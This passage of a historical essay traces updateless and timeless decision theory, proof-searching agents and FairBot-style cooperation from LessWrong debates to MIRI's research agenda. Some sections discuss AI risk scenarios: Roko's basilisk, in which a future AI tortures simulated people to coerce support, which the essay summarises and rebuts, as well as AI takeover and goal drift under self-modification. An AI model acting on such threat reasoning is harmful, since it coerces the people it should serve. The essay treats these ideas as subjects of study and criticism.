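He also became pessimistic about his earlier hope that agents with different goals could reach fair outcomes just by taking account of how their choices were logically connected. Those connections had not been enough even for two copies of one agent that wanted the same thing.

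Robin Hanson had made a similar point in September 2009. Dai had said that UDT seemed to solve all cases of time inconsistency with a single agent. Hanson replied that the ordinary cases in game theory all involve several agents, so it was odd to claim to have solved the problem except in those cases. He returned to his example of punishment, this time with a player B who wants to deter player A from cheating.

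Dai answered that B is wrong to treat the cheating as a settled fact. If A can predict B, then B's decision to punish makes A less likely to have cheated. He conceded that A could use the same reasoning and decide to cheat whatever B would do, expecting B to foresee this and give up on punishment. UDT therefore removes the conflict between B's earlier and later selves, but it doesn't settle whether B deters A or A cheats unpunished.

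Dai had a related doubt about a case in which two people each design an AI to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, with its code hidden from the other side. He thought the designers' choices were independent, so each would want an AI that defected, even if that meant adding an exception to an otherwise cooperative theory. A defender of TDT replied that if two skilled designers are expected to reason alike, their choices are already connected. Dai then imagined a designer with a brain lesion that made him defect without affecting his skill. That designer's AI would beat all the cooperative ones and might take over the world.

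### The puzzles about copies

In June 2012, Dai posted a list of the problems that had led him to UDT. The list includes Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion, the prisoner's dilemma and counterfactual mugging, but a larger part of it concerns observers who do not know which copy they are or which world they are in. That part includes the doomsday argument, according to which our place in the order of human births implies that humanity will probably not last very long, and the simulation argument, which is about whether we are living in a computer simulation.

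It also includes Sleeping Beauty, which shows how UDT deals with such puzzles. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after making her forget the first waking. Philosophers disagree about what probability she should give to tails when she wakes. Some say one half, because the coin is fair and she has learned nothing new. Others say two-thirds, because two of the three possible wakings follow tails.

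UDT instead addresses what she should do. Suppose that each time she wakes she can pay x dollars for a ticket worth $1 if the coin landed tails. A policy of buying gets her one losing ticket on heads and two winning ones on tails, so her expected gain is 0.5 × 2(1 − x) − 0.5x = 1 − 1.5x dollars, and she should buy if the ticket costs less than about 67 cents. If the researchers honor only one purchase per experiment, her expected gain is 0.5(1 − x) − 0.5x = 0.5 − x dollars, and she should buy only below 50 cents. She acts as though tails had a probability of two-thirds in the first case and one half in the second, without having to decide which is the real probability.

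*Another attempt to explain UDT*, a LessWrong post from November 2010, summarizes the idea as "You're all your copies at once." Sleeping Beauty can act as if there were no fact about whether it is Monday or Tuesday until she finds out. People who want to know what she should believe, and not just how she should bet, may think this avoids their question. Jacques Mallah made much the same complaint to Dai on everything-list in 2001.

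Dai wrote his list from memory three years after the theory, but his old messages support it. In June 2002, he described two copies of one person, A and B, who do not know which of them they are and must each choose option 1 or option 2. If A chooses 1, the person wins a good television, and if A chooses 2, a worse one. If B chooses 1, the person wins a stereo, and if B chooses 2, the good television. The person likes a stereo less than either television, but would prefer a television and a stereo to two televisions.

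If each copy thinks she is equally likely to be A or B and considers only the prize she herself will win, she chooses option 2, because it brings a television in either case. The person then ends up with two televisions. If each copy instead thinks of herself as being both A and B, she chooses option 1 and gets the better pair of prizes. At the time, Dai decided that ordinary game theory could explain this result, because neither copy would gain by switching if she expected the other to choose option 1. But the example, which predates UDT by seven years and has no Omega, has the same form as the 2010 problem.

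*Towards a New Decision Theory* also shows the influence of everything-list. In its last example, Dai supposes, as the physicist Max Tegmark does, that every mathematical structure physically exists. An AI would then need preferences about all of mathematics and would try to improve whichever parts depended on its choices. Dai thought a general decision theory should assume this by default, since we cannot rule it out. Someone who had come to decision theory only through Newcomb's problem would have had little reason to propose this.

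### Caring about a world that is not real

Many people find it absurd to pay Omega when they already know they lost the coin toss, and a theory that recommends paying seems to ignore evidence. A commenter on *Another attempt to explain UDT* objected that UDT "propagates ignorance" from the past and would do badly in a casino, where a blackjack player should think about the cards in front of her rather than those she drew in other universes.

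The reply was that UDT does use the evidence, to find out which outcomes a decision affects. In an example from Dai's 2009 post, an AI watches someone draw balls from an urn that holds five red and five white ones. Before each draw, it states the probability that the next ball is red, and its score is higher the more probability it gave to the color that comes up. Suppose the first ball is red. The AI's answer to the input "red" matters only in the orders of drawing that begin with a red ball, and the second ball is also red in four-ninths of those. Its best answer is therefore four-ninths, which is also what Bayes's rule gives.

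The blackjack player is in the same position. Her payout doesn't depend on what she would have done with different cards, so her choice on seeing one hand makes no difference in the worlds where she holds another, and UDT gives the standard advice. It would depart from that advice only if something in another world depended on what she would do in this one.

This answers the casino case, but not the person who has seen tails and asks why she should care about heads. Much later, a LessWrong commenter tried to persuade her with a symmetrical game. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100 and then pays $10,000 if you would have paid on the other side. Someone who cares only about the actual world refuses and always gets nothing, while someone who pays always gets $9,900. But a person who knows that she would decide the same way on both sides can pay for selfish reasons, since she can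 infer from her own payment that Omega predicted she would pay. If Omega asked for $200 on one side and $100 on the other, she could no longer be sure that she would decide the same way on both, and the argument would be much weaker.

Dai's formalism does not settle the matter either, because it assumes an agent with preferences about every program on its list. That agent cares about the heads run as much after seeing tails as it did before. An agent that stopped caring about the heads run once it saw tails would have different preferences, and UDT gives it no reason to change them. The argument for paying is much stronger for someone designing an agent before any coin is flipped. The designer expects to gain $4,950 from each game if the agent pays, and if an agent would refuse, its own earlier self would want to rewrite it.

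The designer still has to decide which games to expect. One reader of Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would *not* have paid Omega. If No-mega turns up with probability q and Omega otherwise, paying is worth 4,950(1 − q) and refusing is worth 10,000q, so paying is better only if q is below about 33 percent. Nesov's defenders answered that Omega is the one who has actually appeared, and that for every No-mega one could imagine another being who rewards the opposite choice. A UDT agent can accept the first answer without updating on the evidence, because the input "Omega is asking for $100" is likely to occur in Omega's game, and the agent's response to that input matters mainly in that game.

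In September 2009, Yudkowsky said he still had not switched to UDT outright, for two reasons. He worried that an agent should accept Omega's offers based on Omega's probabilities, even where its own prior differed. He also thought UDT could not tell people what to believe, so the questions about observers remained open.

UDT agents do treat what they learn by simulating a predictor as settled, and this can cost them money. If an agent has far more computing power than Omega, Omega can reason that the agent will simulate it, learn what it has predicted, and then take both boxes because the prediction no longer seems to depend on the choice. So Omega leaves the opaque box empty. A person who could not simulate Omega would take one box and get the million. The same weakness could help a human who has to split $10 with a superintelligence. Each writes down a demand, and both get nothing if the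 demands add up to more than $10. The human can demand $9, knowing that the superintelligence will foresee this and settle for $1.

The obvious remedy is an agent that does not update on mathematical facts either. Thirteen years after *Another attempt to explain UDT* was posted, Dai commented there that both problems were still open because nobody knew how to build such an agent without causing other problems.

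## 2009 to 2012: the Singularity Institute makes decision theory a priority

The Singularity Institute began bringing LessWrong readers into its work in the summer of 2009, just as Yudkowsky and Dai were publishing their theories on the site. Fifteen readers gathered in Santa Clara, California, to work on reducing existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. In *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (Salamon, 2009), Anna Salamon, who worked at the institute, then invited others to come at any time of year. The first of the five sample projects she listed was research and writing on decision theory, anthropic reasoning and "other non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI".

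### From the forum to the institute

Fellows got room, board and, if they needed it, airfare, but no other pay. Decision theory was one of many interests in the house. Salamon was also looking for web designers, managers and people with legal training, and her other projects included a forecasting website and popular videos about AI risk. A software developer from Sweden who stayed for five weeks in 2009 worked on the forecasting website and the website for the institute's annual conference. He remembered discussing "weird forms of decision theories".

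Many of the fellows had first heard of the institute through LessWrong, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The mission on the institute's tax forms was originally to create a Friendly AI, but from 2010 it was to develop "the theory and particulars" of a safe one and to encourage other researchers.

People working on the new theories had a mailing list called decision-theory-workshop, and they debated whether to publish papers on UDT. Some of the most productive did not work for the institute. When readers discussed who would continue the research if Yudkowsky no longer could, one of them pointed out that Dai had done the most to build on Yudkowsky's ideas but was not an employee, and that his interest in the subject had not come from the institute.

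In 2011 the institute began taking on such people as research associates. *The Singularity Institute is expanding its research program* describes these associates, who got no salary but could have their travel paid when they presented relevant work at conferences. A reader asked whether they had enough support to do research full time and was told they did not, because the scheme was meant to support more research at almost no extra cost.

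Vladimir Slepnev, a regular contributor to the decision theory discussions, became an associate while working at Google. He recalled years later that he had joined hoping to do the mathematics of decision theory, but had found less of the kind he liked than he expected, and many email discussions about saving the world. He tried hard to follow them at first, but they overwhelmed him, and he left later that year.

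The institute's staff spent less of their time on decision theory than its president, Michael Vassar, implied when he called the institute a "decision theory think-tank" on Twitter. Karnofsky (2011), of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the staff in February and learned that Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality. Vassar was planning a panel of experts to make sense of research on questions such as diet. The fellows were working on the Fermi paradox (why we see no sign of aliens) and on formalising and revising UDT. Their programme ended that March, and the institute replaced it with a summer course in rationality. *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* reports that Jasen Murray, who had run the programme, resigned at the end of the summer.

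The institute was spending about $500,000 a year, and the fellows cost it about $15,000 a month. Decision theory suited an organisation of that size because people who enjoyed it would work on it for room and board or for nothing. Yudkowsky said in 2009 that he could hand the subject to others, who then did most of the work on it.

### The reasons given at the time

In the discussion of *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, one participant who worked on decision theory said that Yudkowsky or someone else at the institute would be better at explaining why the subject was interesting for Friendly AI.

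The institute usually explained its interest in decision theory by pointing to self-modification. Staff told Karnofsky that one of the main questions in their theoretical work was how to build a system that can keep rewriting its own source code without changing its overall goal. A seed AI would use its current decision procedure to judge each proposed rewrite, so a flaw in that procedure could affect every later version.

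*So You Want to Save the World*, an overview of open problems in the field, asks how an agent considering a radical change to the way it makes decisions can be sure that the change will not lower its expected utility by its own standards. Yudkowsky argued that existing decision theories have difficulty with this because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Suppose an AI rewrites itself only after proving that the new version is safe. The new version will also act on what it proves, so the old one needs to know that whatever the new one proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, a consistent system of mathematics can prove that a statement is true if the system proves it only when it can already prove the statement itself. If both versions use the same system, the AI therefore cannot trust the new version's proofs in general. It would have to work through each of the new version's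 conclusions itself, and would gain little from the rewrite.

The self-modification problem does not involve Omega. The same overview has a separate entry for a timeless decision theory "with the bugs worked out", which cites Newcomb's problem and Solomon's problem as evidence that neither CDT nor EDT is ideal. An agent could give the right answer to every Newcomb-like problem and still be unable to trust its successor. Self-modification is therefore a good reason to study how agents reason about themselves, but it supports work on Newcomb's problem only to the extent that the AI will meet other agents that can predict it.

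On 9 October 2010, Vladimir Nesov, who had posted the counterfactual mugging problem, published *Recommended Reading for Friendly AI Research* (Nesov, 2010), a list for people who wanted to prepare for that work. He recommended Yudkowsky's essays as an introduction, then listed Drescher's book, a draft of the TDT paper, and thirteen LessWrong posts on decision theory and related questions. He also listed ten mathematics textbooks, from an elementary introduction to category theory to a graduate text on set theory, but none on artificial intelligence.

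Nesov thought the main mystery was how to define a Friendly AI's goal. Nobody had a technical understanding of what people want, so it was too early to ask how a machine could pursue it efficiently. He hoped that decision theory would show how to work out any agent's preferences from its program, using a notion of preference general enough to cover human beings. He said that even if researchers had a million working copies of human minds in a virtual world, and an oracle that could prove anything provable about them, nobody would know how to begin building a Friendly AI.

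He called decision theory his best guess at a useful subgoal and could not promise that studying a "truckload of textbooks" would lead to any results. But he knew how to read textbooks and not how to make progress on Friendly AI, so he would keep reading until he found something better to do. In November 2011 he added a note saying he no longer endorsed the emphasis of the mathematics list or some of the books on it.

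A commenter complained that none of the references mentioned existing AI research, and asked whether the mathematics had helped solve any practical problem, such as vision or language. Without a defined problem and a way to measure progress, he wrote, the site risked becoming "a mathematical social club, or worse, a probability based religion". Nesov repeated that it was pointless to learn how to solve a problem efficiently if one did not want it solved. The commenter agreed that the goal mattered but thought that trying to solve a problem also helps to define it, as happens in academic research. His example was an AI that learned to predict how people would feel in different societies, and could then look for the one they would like best. Nesov answered that an AI built to maximise a predicted feeling would find a stimulus that produced it, and that this would not be anything people wanted.

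The commenter then asked whether a robot version of Nesov or Yudkowsky could solve the problem faster than they could. Nesov replied that, besides working quickly, the robot would have to keep its original goal through "quadrillions of incompletely understood self-modifications". This danger is real, but Nesov assumed that the robot would be free to rewrite itself before solving the problem.

Dai had raised a similar possibility in 2009. He still thought that an AI should be able to come up with ideas like UDT by itself. He also thought that learning how people come up with such ideas might matter more than finding a decision theory, since the AI would otherwise be stuck with its makers' mistakes. Yudkowsky pointed out that Dai had found his decision theory long before he had any method for finding decision theories. Yudkowsky did not think this was a coincidence, because someone who understood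 even part of such a method could run it in their own head and would soon solve the original problem.

In a 2012 comment he stated the argument more generally, saying he was skeptical of any plan to have an AI compute the answer to a philosophical question that its makers could not answer themselves. A computer can help with questions that are well specified but need more calculation than one person can do. Philosophical questions, he argued, are hard because nobody knows which procedure would give the right answer, and someone who had the procedure could probably get the answer with little computing power. To illustrate this, he asked readers to imagine being told that a program needed a thousand years of processor time to solve the problem of free will.

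This is a strong argument against writing a program to print out the correct decision theory. It is a weaker argument against building a machine that does philosophy the way people do. Yudkowsky and Dai had made progress on decision theory without a written procedure for it, and a good enough copy of either might do the same. Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that anyone could know in advance that the machine's answer would be right, but he did not say the approach was impossible in principle.

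### Why this subject and not another

In December 2010, LessWrong readers debated whether anyone could divide Friendly AI research into tasks specific enough to work on. One commenter accepted that decision theory would be a clear way forward if people could also finish all the later steps before self-improving machines overtook them. But no one had described those later steps in any detail, so the commenter saw no reason to rank decision theory above other basic science.

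The commenter gave solid-state physics as an example. Advances in it might lead to technologies that meet people's needs cheaply. That might reduce political unrest, which might make armies more careful with AI and so give researchers time to find a better approach. The commenter also thought that if the plan ever became detailed enough to look feasible, academics would take an interest and solve the problems of decision theory on their own. They admitted finding the subject unattractive and perhaps underrating it for that reason, and urged those who disagreed to write up their case in full.

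The comparison is a little unfair. Getting from physics to safe AI involves the behaviour of whole societies, while a theory of how agents should choose is at least about the thing the institute wanted to build. But the objection about the missing steps was sound. Nesov based his case for decision theory on his best guess, and the reading list doesn't cover what should follow once the theory is finished.

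Another reader thought the basic theory was simple, since an agent just maximises expected utility, and that the hard part was doing so efficiently. He thought the idea that special corrections for "esoteric" cases would make machines safer came mostly from Yudkowsky, and he was glad not to have to promote it. Someone replied that Hutter's AIXI would go badly wrong even with unlimited computing power, because its decision theory was broken. The first reader partly agreed, but he expected ordinary developers to get a long way before such faults mattered. He thought they could fix the faults later with the help of smarter machines, and that nobody would buy a machine that didn't work. He said that only a concern with security could justify working on the faults so early. The institute could accept that last point and continue the work, because its whole purpose was to prevent the first powerful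 AI from causing a disaster.

Dai had come to UDT by a different route from Yudkowsky, and Drescher had his own defence of one-boxing, but Yudkowsky had a great deal of influence over what LessWrong discussed. A commenter quoted in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress* wondered why the forum discussed broad strategy for dealing with superhuman AI so little compared with decision theory. The commenter suggested that this was perhaps because most posts were responses to Yudkowsky's, and he had never written one about strategy.

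### Roko's post

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko combined several of the community's ideas into an argument that became notorious as Roko's basilisk. (In science fiction, a basilisk is an idea or image that harms the mind of anyone who encounters it.) Roko supposed that a future Friendly AI would want to have been built sooner. It might therefore torture copies of people who had known this and not given money to the project.

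*Explaining Roko's Basilisk* traces the argument to three ideas that few people outside the community shared. The first, from Newcomb's problem, is that a present choice can depend on a prediction. The second, suggested by TDT, is that an agent might carry out a threat even when it is too late to change anyone's behaviour, just as the hitchhiker pays once he is safely in town. The third, which many readers accepted, is that people should care about an accurate copy of themselves as much as about themselves.

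The argument has a serious gap. The hitchhiker has a reason to pay because Ekman can read his face, but nobody in 2010 could read the decisions of an AI that did not exist. The AI's actual choice would therefore have had no effect on what people did then, and torturing copies would have gained it nothing. A person can also resolve to ignore all such threats, which gives the AI no reason to make them.

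Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* reports that he did so because the idea could hurt people even if it was wrong, and because readers who kept thinking about it might find a version that worked. The ban lasted about five years and drew far more attention to the post than it would have had otherwise.

Slepnev later defended Roko. He said the post was like other proposals people were discussing then, such as Rolf Nelson's plan to deter a rogue AI, and thought Yudkowsky had overreacted. Another participant replied that inventing an idea that harms its readers and then publishing it is stupid if you believe in it and nasty if you don't. The same participant thought Yudkowsky was entitled to delete what he liked from his own blog, but someone pointed out that LessWrong was by then a community site.

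Slepnev is right about the reasoning. Nelson had people threaten a machine with simulation, and Roko had a machine threaten people. But Roko's argument threatened its own readers, who by its logic had been safe until they read it, while Nelson's put its readers in no danger. An editor therefore has good reason to treat the posts differently, even if he thinks both arguments fail.

### Whether the research could do harm

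Some contributors came to doubt that decision theory was as harmless as Salamon had suggested. One member of the mailing list had mostly stopped working on it because it seemed to help an unfriendly AI as much as a Friendly one. He thought ethics and the study of philosophical method were the only safe topics within Friendly AI, and that an organisation could not advance either by spending money.

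He argued the point with a defender of the institute's research, who compared decision theory with brain scanning. Better scanning might help people copy human minds onto computers, which some thought was a safer route to superhuman intelligence. The defender said that better scanning would help careless projects as much as careful ones, and that decision theory was better targeted because it was useful in itself and also brought talented people into AI safety.

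The critic answered that research can be well targeted and still do more harm than good. Suppose that work on decision theory makes Friendly AI ten times as likely and unfriendly AI only 1.1 times as likely. If Friendly AI originally had probability f and unfriendly AI had probability u, the work adds 9f to the chance of the good outcome and 0.1u to the chance of the bad one. If the two outcomes matter equally, the work is worth doing only when f is more than a ninetieth of u. With a 50 percent chance of unfriendly AI, the chance of Friendly AI must start above about 0.56 percent. The critic thought the actual chance might well be too low, because a Friendly AI project would have to settle ancient questions about ethics and consciousness within a few decades, build the answers into a working design without serious mistakes, and finish before anyone else.

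The defender thought decision theory could make unfriendly AI 10 percent more likely only if it were central to AI, and most people he had talked to considered it a very small part. The critic agreed that they were probably right but had never seen a strong argument for their view. He could imagine that the right decision theory and a few other pieces of technology would be enough to build an AI.

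The institute's position was consistent, but it held only under narrow conditions. Decision theory had to matter enough to building a safe AI to deserve scarce researchers, yet so little to building a dangerous one that they could publish their results. Both could be true if an AI's makers needed to understand how its goals survive a rewrite only when they cared what those goals were, which was plausible but which no one had shown.

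Another commenter suspected that an AI would need insights about reflection, or reasoning about itself, before it could be truly dangerous. If so, the institute's support for decision theory might make it "one of the most dangerous institutions around". A reader thought this was much too hopeful about other kinds of AI. A chess program wins without reflecting on itself, and an AI with a good knowledge of physics and enough power might also push humanity aside without reflecting, just as people can step on insects without studying them. The first commenter agreed that this was the most likely case but expected humanity to lose if it was true, and so preferred to think about cases in which the institute's choices could still make a difference.

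The institute was wary of publishing anything that could help people build a general AI, and its supporters disagreed about how secretive it should be. One commenter on *The Singularity Institute is expanding its research program* argued that secrecy made sense only if the institute could find all the necessary ideas alone. He saw little sign of that after ten years, though Yudkowsky believed only a handful of insights were missing. Another supporter of open work thought the community was still too weak to close itself off and its ideas too feeble to pose much risk. He expected secrecy to make sense later.

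### Credibility with outsiders

Decision theory also gave the institute some results it could show to donors. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) lists the TDT paper among the institute's key achievements and presents the earlier progress on decision theory at LessWrong as the model for solving other problems with readers' help. The institute planned to invite four to eight more researchers working on AI, decision theory and related fields, even if donations did not rise. With another $500,000, it would hire two full-time researchers and run a two-week summer programme for people who had qualified for mathematics or computing olympiad training. Participants would learn about decision theory and anthropic reasoning and try some research. The institute hoped to find future staff among them.

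The publications did not persuade Karnofsky. In the February 2011 interview he accepted that an unfriendly AI could destroy humanity and that a Friendly one would be enormously valuable. But he thought the institute had achieved little that others had tried and failed to do, and he questioned the relevance of its philosophy papers. If its staff had rare insights into AI, he said, they should be able to make money from harmless products such as translation programs. The staff replied that general knowledge about building AI might be dangerous to release. They said they were trying to publish more in academic journals, and he said he would wait for results.

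On 11 May 2012 Holden Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute to donors. His earlier doubts were about whether people outside the community could see evidence that the institute's researchers were unusually good, and did not depend on any view about Newcomb's problem. The decision theory could give him little evidence of this because LessWrong's own readers had developed and judged it.

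The same complaint came up when readers sent questions to the institute's new director, Luke Muehlhauser. One reader claimed in *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack* that essentially no academics believed the institute was doing high-quality research. Someone answered that the well-known philosopher David Chalmers had called its decision theory work a major advance. But Chalmers had ties to the institute, which said in *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011), a fundraising appeal, that it had helped him write his paper on superhuman AI.

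Philosophers were also the easiest academics to reach with this material. A reader of *Funding Good Research* asked why the institute had aimed a paper on decision theory at philosophers, when mathematicians, economists and computer scientists at least talked to one another and philosophers mostly did not join in. The reader suggested that only philosophers paid any attention to Newcomb's problem, and that the institute would probably have to write an extra paper to explain its importance to anyone else.

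## 2010 to 2018: from agents written as programs to MIRI's published agenda

Updateless decision theory relied on a mathematical intuition that Dai could not explain. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, posted on 12 August 2010, Slepnev (2010) replaced it with a search for mathematical proofs. His post shifted the discussion from how agents ought to choose to what certain programs provably do, and most of the technical work of the next few years studied that second question.

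### Searching for proofs

Slepnev's setting has two programs. The agent program returns a number that stands for an action. The world program runs the agent program wherever the agent's decision matters, then returns the payoff. Nothing is random, and the agent has the complete source code of both programs. If 1 stands for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing, the world program for Newcomb's problem has two steps:

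1. Run the agent program. Put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it returns 1, and nothing if it returns 2.
2. Run the agent program again. Pay out the opaque box if it returns 1, and both boxes if it returns 2.

The first run is Omega's prediction and the second is the choice.

The agent searches all proofs up to some maximum length for theorems of the form "if the agent returns a, the world returns u". It then returns the a from the theorem with the largest u. In Newcomb's problem it quickly proves that returning 1 implies a payoff of $1,000,000 and that returning 2 implies $1,000, so it returns 1 and takes one box. It can prove this without examining its own code, because two runs of the same program must give the same result.

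Only one of those theorems describes something that happens. The theorem about returning 2 is vacuously true, because the agent returns 1 and in standard logic "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. The agent has compared its actual choice with an impossible one. Yudkowsky had said that an agent can do this as long as it does not know which of its outputs are impossible, and Slepnev's agent never finds out. Suppose it proved that it would not return 2. It could then also prove that returning 2 implies a payoff of a billion dollars, or any other sum, so it would return 2 and contradict its own proof. This cannot happen if the axioms are consistent and the agent has room to extend the proof by a few lines.

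Slepnev admitted that the method was completely impractical. He wanted to show that a program can have complete information about itself and still weigh its options. One reader asked what the proofs added to a simpler method. In that method, the agent replaces every call to itself with 1 and runs the world program, does the same with 2, and picks the number that gives the better result. Slepnev answered that the proofs did not add much in this example, but his agent would also detect a different program that provably gave the same output as its own.

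On 5 September, Nesov (2010) took up that case in *Controlling Constant Programs*. He supposed that Omega predicts the agent with a second program, which is written quite differently but always gives the same answer as the agent. An agent that looked only for copies of its own code would find just one, at the final choice, so it would treat the prediction as fixed and take both boxes, as CDT recommends. Slepnev's agent can prove that the two programs agree, so it takes one box. Nesov concluded that an agent has to work out for itself which parts of the world depend on its decision, and that the statement of a problem should not tell it. He called the agent's influence "ambient control" because it may turn up anywhere in the world program.

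This improved on timeless decision theory, in which Yudkowsky had drawn the arrows from the computation to the rest of the world by hand. A proof-searching agent finds the connections itself, at least in worlds simple enough for it to prove theorems about. But participants now needed to know mathematical logic. In the comments on Slepnev's post, Dai mentioned that he had never been able to follow the messages of a prolific member of everything-list, and wondered whether he should have tried harder to learn logic.

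### Proofs that mislead the agent

Slepnev's argument guarantees that the agent will receive the payoff it proved for the action it chose, but not that it has judged its other options correctly. Suppose the agent proves that returning 1 implies a payoff of 5 and that returning 2 implies 1,000. It will return 2 and receive 1,000, but as a reader pointed out in a comment on the post, the argument does not show that it would have received 5 by returning 1.

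This can go badly wrong for an agent that acts as soon as it has proved a payoff for each action. Suppose the first statement it tries to prove in Newcomb's problem is S: "if I take one box I get nothing, and if I take both I get $1,000". If it finds a proof, it takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The second half of S is then true, and the first half is vacuously true because the agent did not take one box. So if S has a proof, S is true. The agent's axioms prove this, so by Löb's theorem they also prove S. The agent therefore finds a proof of S and gets only $1,000, although it has proved nothing false. People working on these agents called such proofs spurious.

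Slepnev's original agent avoids this trap because it collects all the theorems it can before acting, so it would also prove that one-boxing implies $1,000,000. This works only if that proof is short enough for the agent to find.

The difficulty gets worse when an agent relies on probabilities instead of proofs, as an AI in the real world would almost always have to. The same reader described a world that pays 1,000 for returning 1 and 5 for returning 2. Suppose the agent's mathematical intuition is 99 percent sure that returning 1 implies a payoff of 1, and just as sure that returning 2 implies a payoff of 5. The agent returns 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, the first only because the agent did not return 1, so checking how often the intuition was right would not reveal the fault.

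In the comments on *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov mentioned a remedy known as the chicken rule: if the agent proves that it will not take some action, it immediately takes that action. No consistent set of axioms can then prove that an action is impossible, because the agent would respond to the proof by taking the action. This also gets rid of S. "One-boxing implies $0" and "one-boxing implies $1,000,000" together imply that the agent doesn't take one box. The agent can't prove that, so if the second statement has a proof, the first does not. The rule works for an agent that can search without limit, but it only prevents one kind of error. It doesn't explain what it means to say that a program would have done better with a different output.

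### When more computing power hurts

In April 2010, Gary Drescher proposed the "agent simulates predictor" problem, in which a powerful agent simulates Omega and so finds the opaque box empty. Slepnev (2011) presented it to LessWrong in *Example decision theory problem* as a sample of the work on the decision-theory-workshop mailing list.

A later post, *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, shows when the extra power does harm. A program can prove more by searching through longer proofs or by starting from stronger axioms. The post uses two standard sets of axioms, Peano arithmetic for whole numbers and the stronger ZFC for set theory. ZFC can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove about itself.

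| Agent | Omega | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong axioms, short proofs only | Weak axioms, proofs of any length | One box, $1,000,000 |
| Weak axioms, proofs of any length | Strong axioms, short proofs only | Both boxes, $1,000 |

In both versions, Omega fills the box if it finds a proof that the agent takes only that box. The agent first looks for a proof that some action will bring the largest payoff, then the next largest, and so on.

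In the version where the agent does well, its search ends after a fixed number of steps. Omega can therefore prove what the agent does by writing out every step, even if the proof is enormous. The agent doesn't have to read this proof. Because it knows that the proof exists and that Omega's axioms prove only truths, it can show in a few lines that Omega predicts one-boxing if and only if the agent takes one box. It then proves that one-boxing implies $1,000,000, and takes one box.

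In the other version, Omega has the limited search, and the agent can write out every step of it and learn the prediction. If Omega has predicted one-boxing, the agent proves that taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 and takes both. If Omega has predicted two-boxing, the agent proves that taking both brings $1,000 and also takes both. With its stronger axioms, Omega can prove in a few steps that the agent will take both boxes either way, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

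A reader pointed out that the agent's axioms cannot show that Omega's are consistent. As far as the agent can prove, the prediction might be wrong, so taking both boxes is arguably right. But the reader still found it worrying that the agent proves that one-boxing brings nothing and cannot prove that it brings $1,000,000. In an earlier discussion of Drescher's problem, someone had suggested that the agent could notice that any very long proof earns it only $1,000 and stop before reaching one. The reply was that the agent could discover this but could not act on it, because the theory required it to use whatever it had proved, even though using the long proof loses it money.

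### Cooperation through Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem makes spurious proofs possible and prevents an AI from fully trusting its successor, but it also solves a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Yudkowsky had claimed that two AIs would cooperate if they read each other's code, but he could defend this only for AIs that reasoned symmetrically. Game theorists already knew of a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of it cooperate and no opponent can exploit it, but it would defect against a copy with even one variable renamed.

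According to Nesov, Slepnev was the first to write an explicit algorithm that overcame this kind of obstacle, by proving the facts it needed in order to cooperate. The Singularity Institute, by then renamed MIRI, developed the idea in a 2013 paper, a later version of which appeared at a workshop in 2014. The paper's basic program, FairBot, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects.

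When two FairBots meet, each waits for a proof about the other, and it seems that neither could ever begin. Löb's theorem breaks the circle:

1. Suppose that there is a proof that both programs cooperate.
2. Each program would then find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate.
3. The programs' axioms are strong enough to establish this, so they prove the statement "if it is provable that both cooperate, then both cooperate".
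4. By Löb's theorem, it follows that they also prove that both cooperate.
5. Each program finds that proof and cooperates.

The two programs do not need the same code, as long as each searches far enough for a proof. An opponent cannot exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that the opponent will too, and reliable axioms do not prove falsehoods.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although FairBot would gain by defecting. Yudkowsky had wanted an agent that cooperated only with players whose cooperation depended on its own. PrudentBot, a program in MIRI's paper, comes close to this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and defects against programs that cooperate unconditionally. The second proof needs slightly stronger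 axioms because FairBot defects when its search for a proof fails, and proving that the search will fail requires assuming that the original axioms are consistent.

These theorems support Yudkowsky's claim for programs that can prove things about each other. They are weaker evidence against CDT than they may seem, because a causal decision theorist who had to submit a program to this game could choose FairBot. The opponent reads the code, and its contents cause the opponent to cooperate. The theorems also don't determine which bargain two programs should strike when there are several ways to cooperate and each side prefers a different one.

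### The case MIRI made to AI researchers

Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) made the case for this research to readers who had not followed the blogs. MIRI, where both worked, first released the paper as a technical report, and a 2015 conference on artificial general intelligence accepted a shorter version.

Soares and Fallenstein started from the limits of testing. In 2002, two researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. Running on real hardware, the algorithm turned the tracks of the circuit board into a crude radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein argued that an AI more intelligent than people will also meet situations its makers did not imagine, so the makers should understand why its method of choosing works. They argued that this requires a definition of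 the best available decision, even if no computer could ever calculate it, and that people without such a definition were probably not ready to build an approximation. Their argument also depends on the premise that a mistake by such an AI could be catastrophic, because engineers have often built things that worked long before anyone had an ideal theory of them.

The paper cites Nozick for the name "Newcomblike problems", but its own examples involve an AI that has grown rich on the stock market and an honest researcher who can predict what the AI will do from its source code, rather than Newcomb's boxes.

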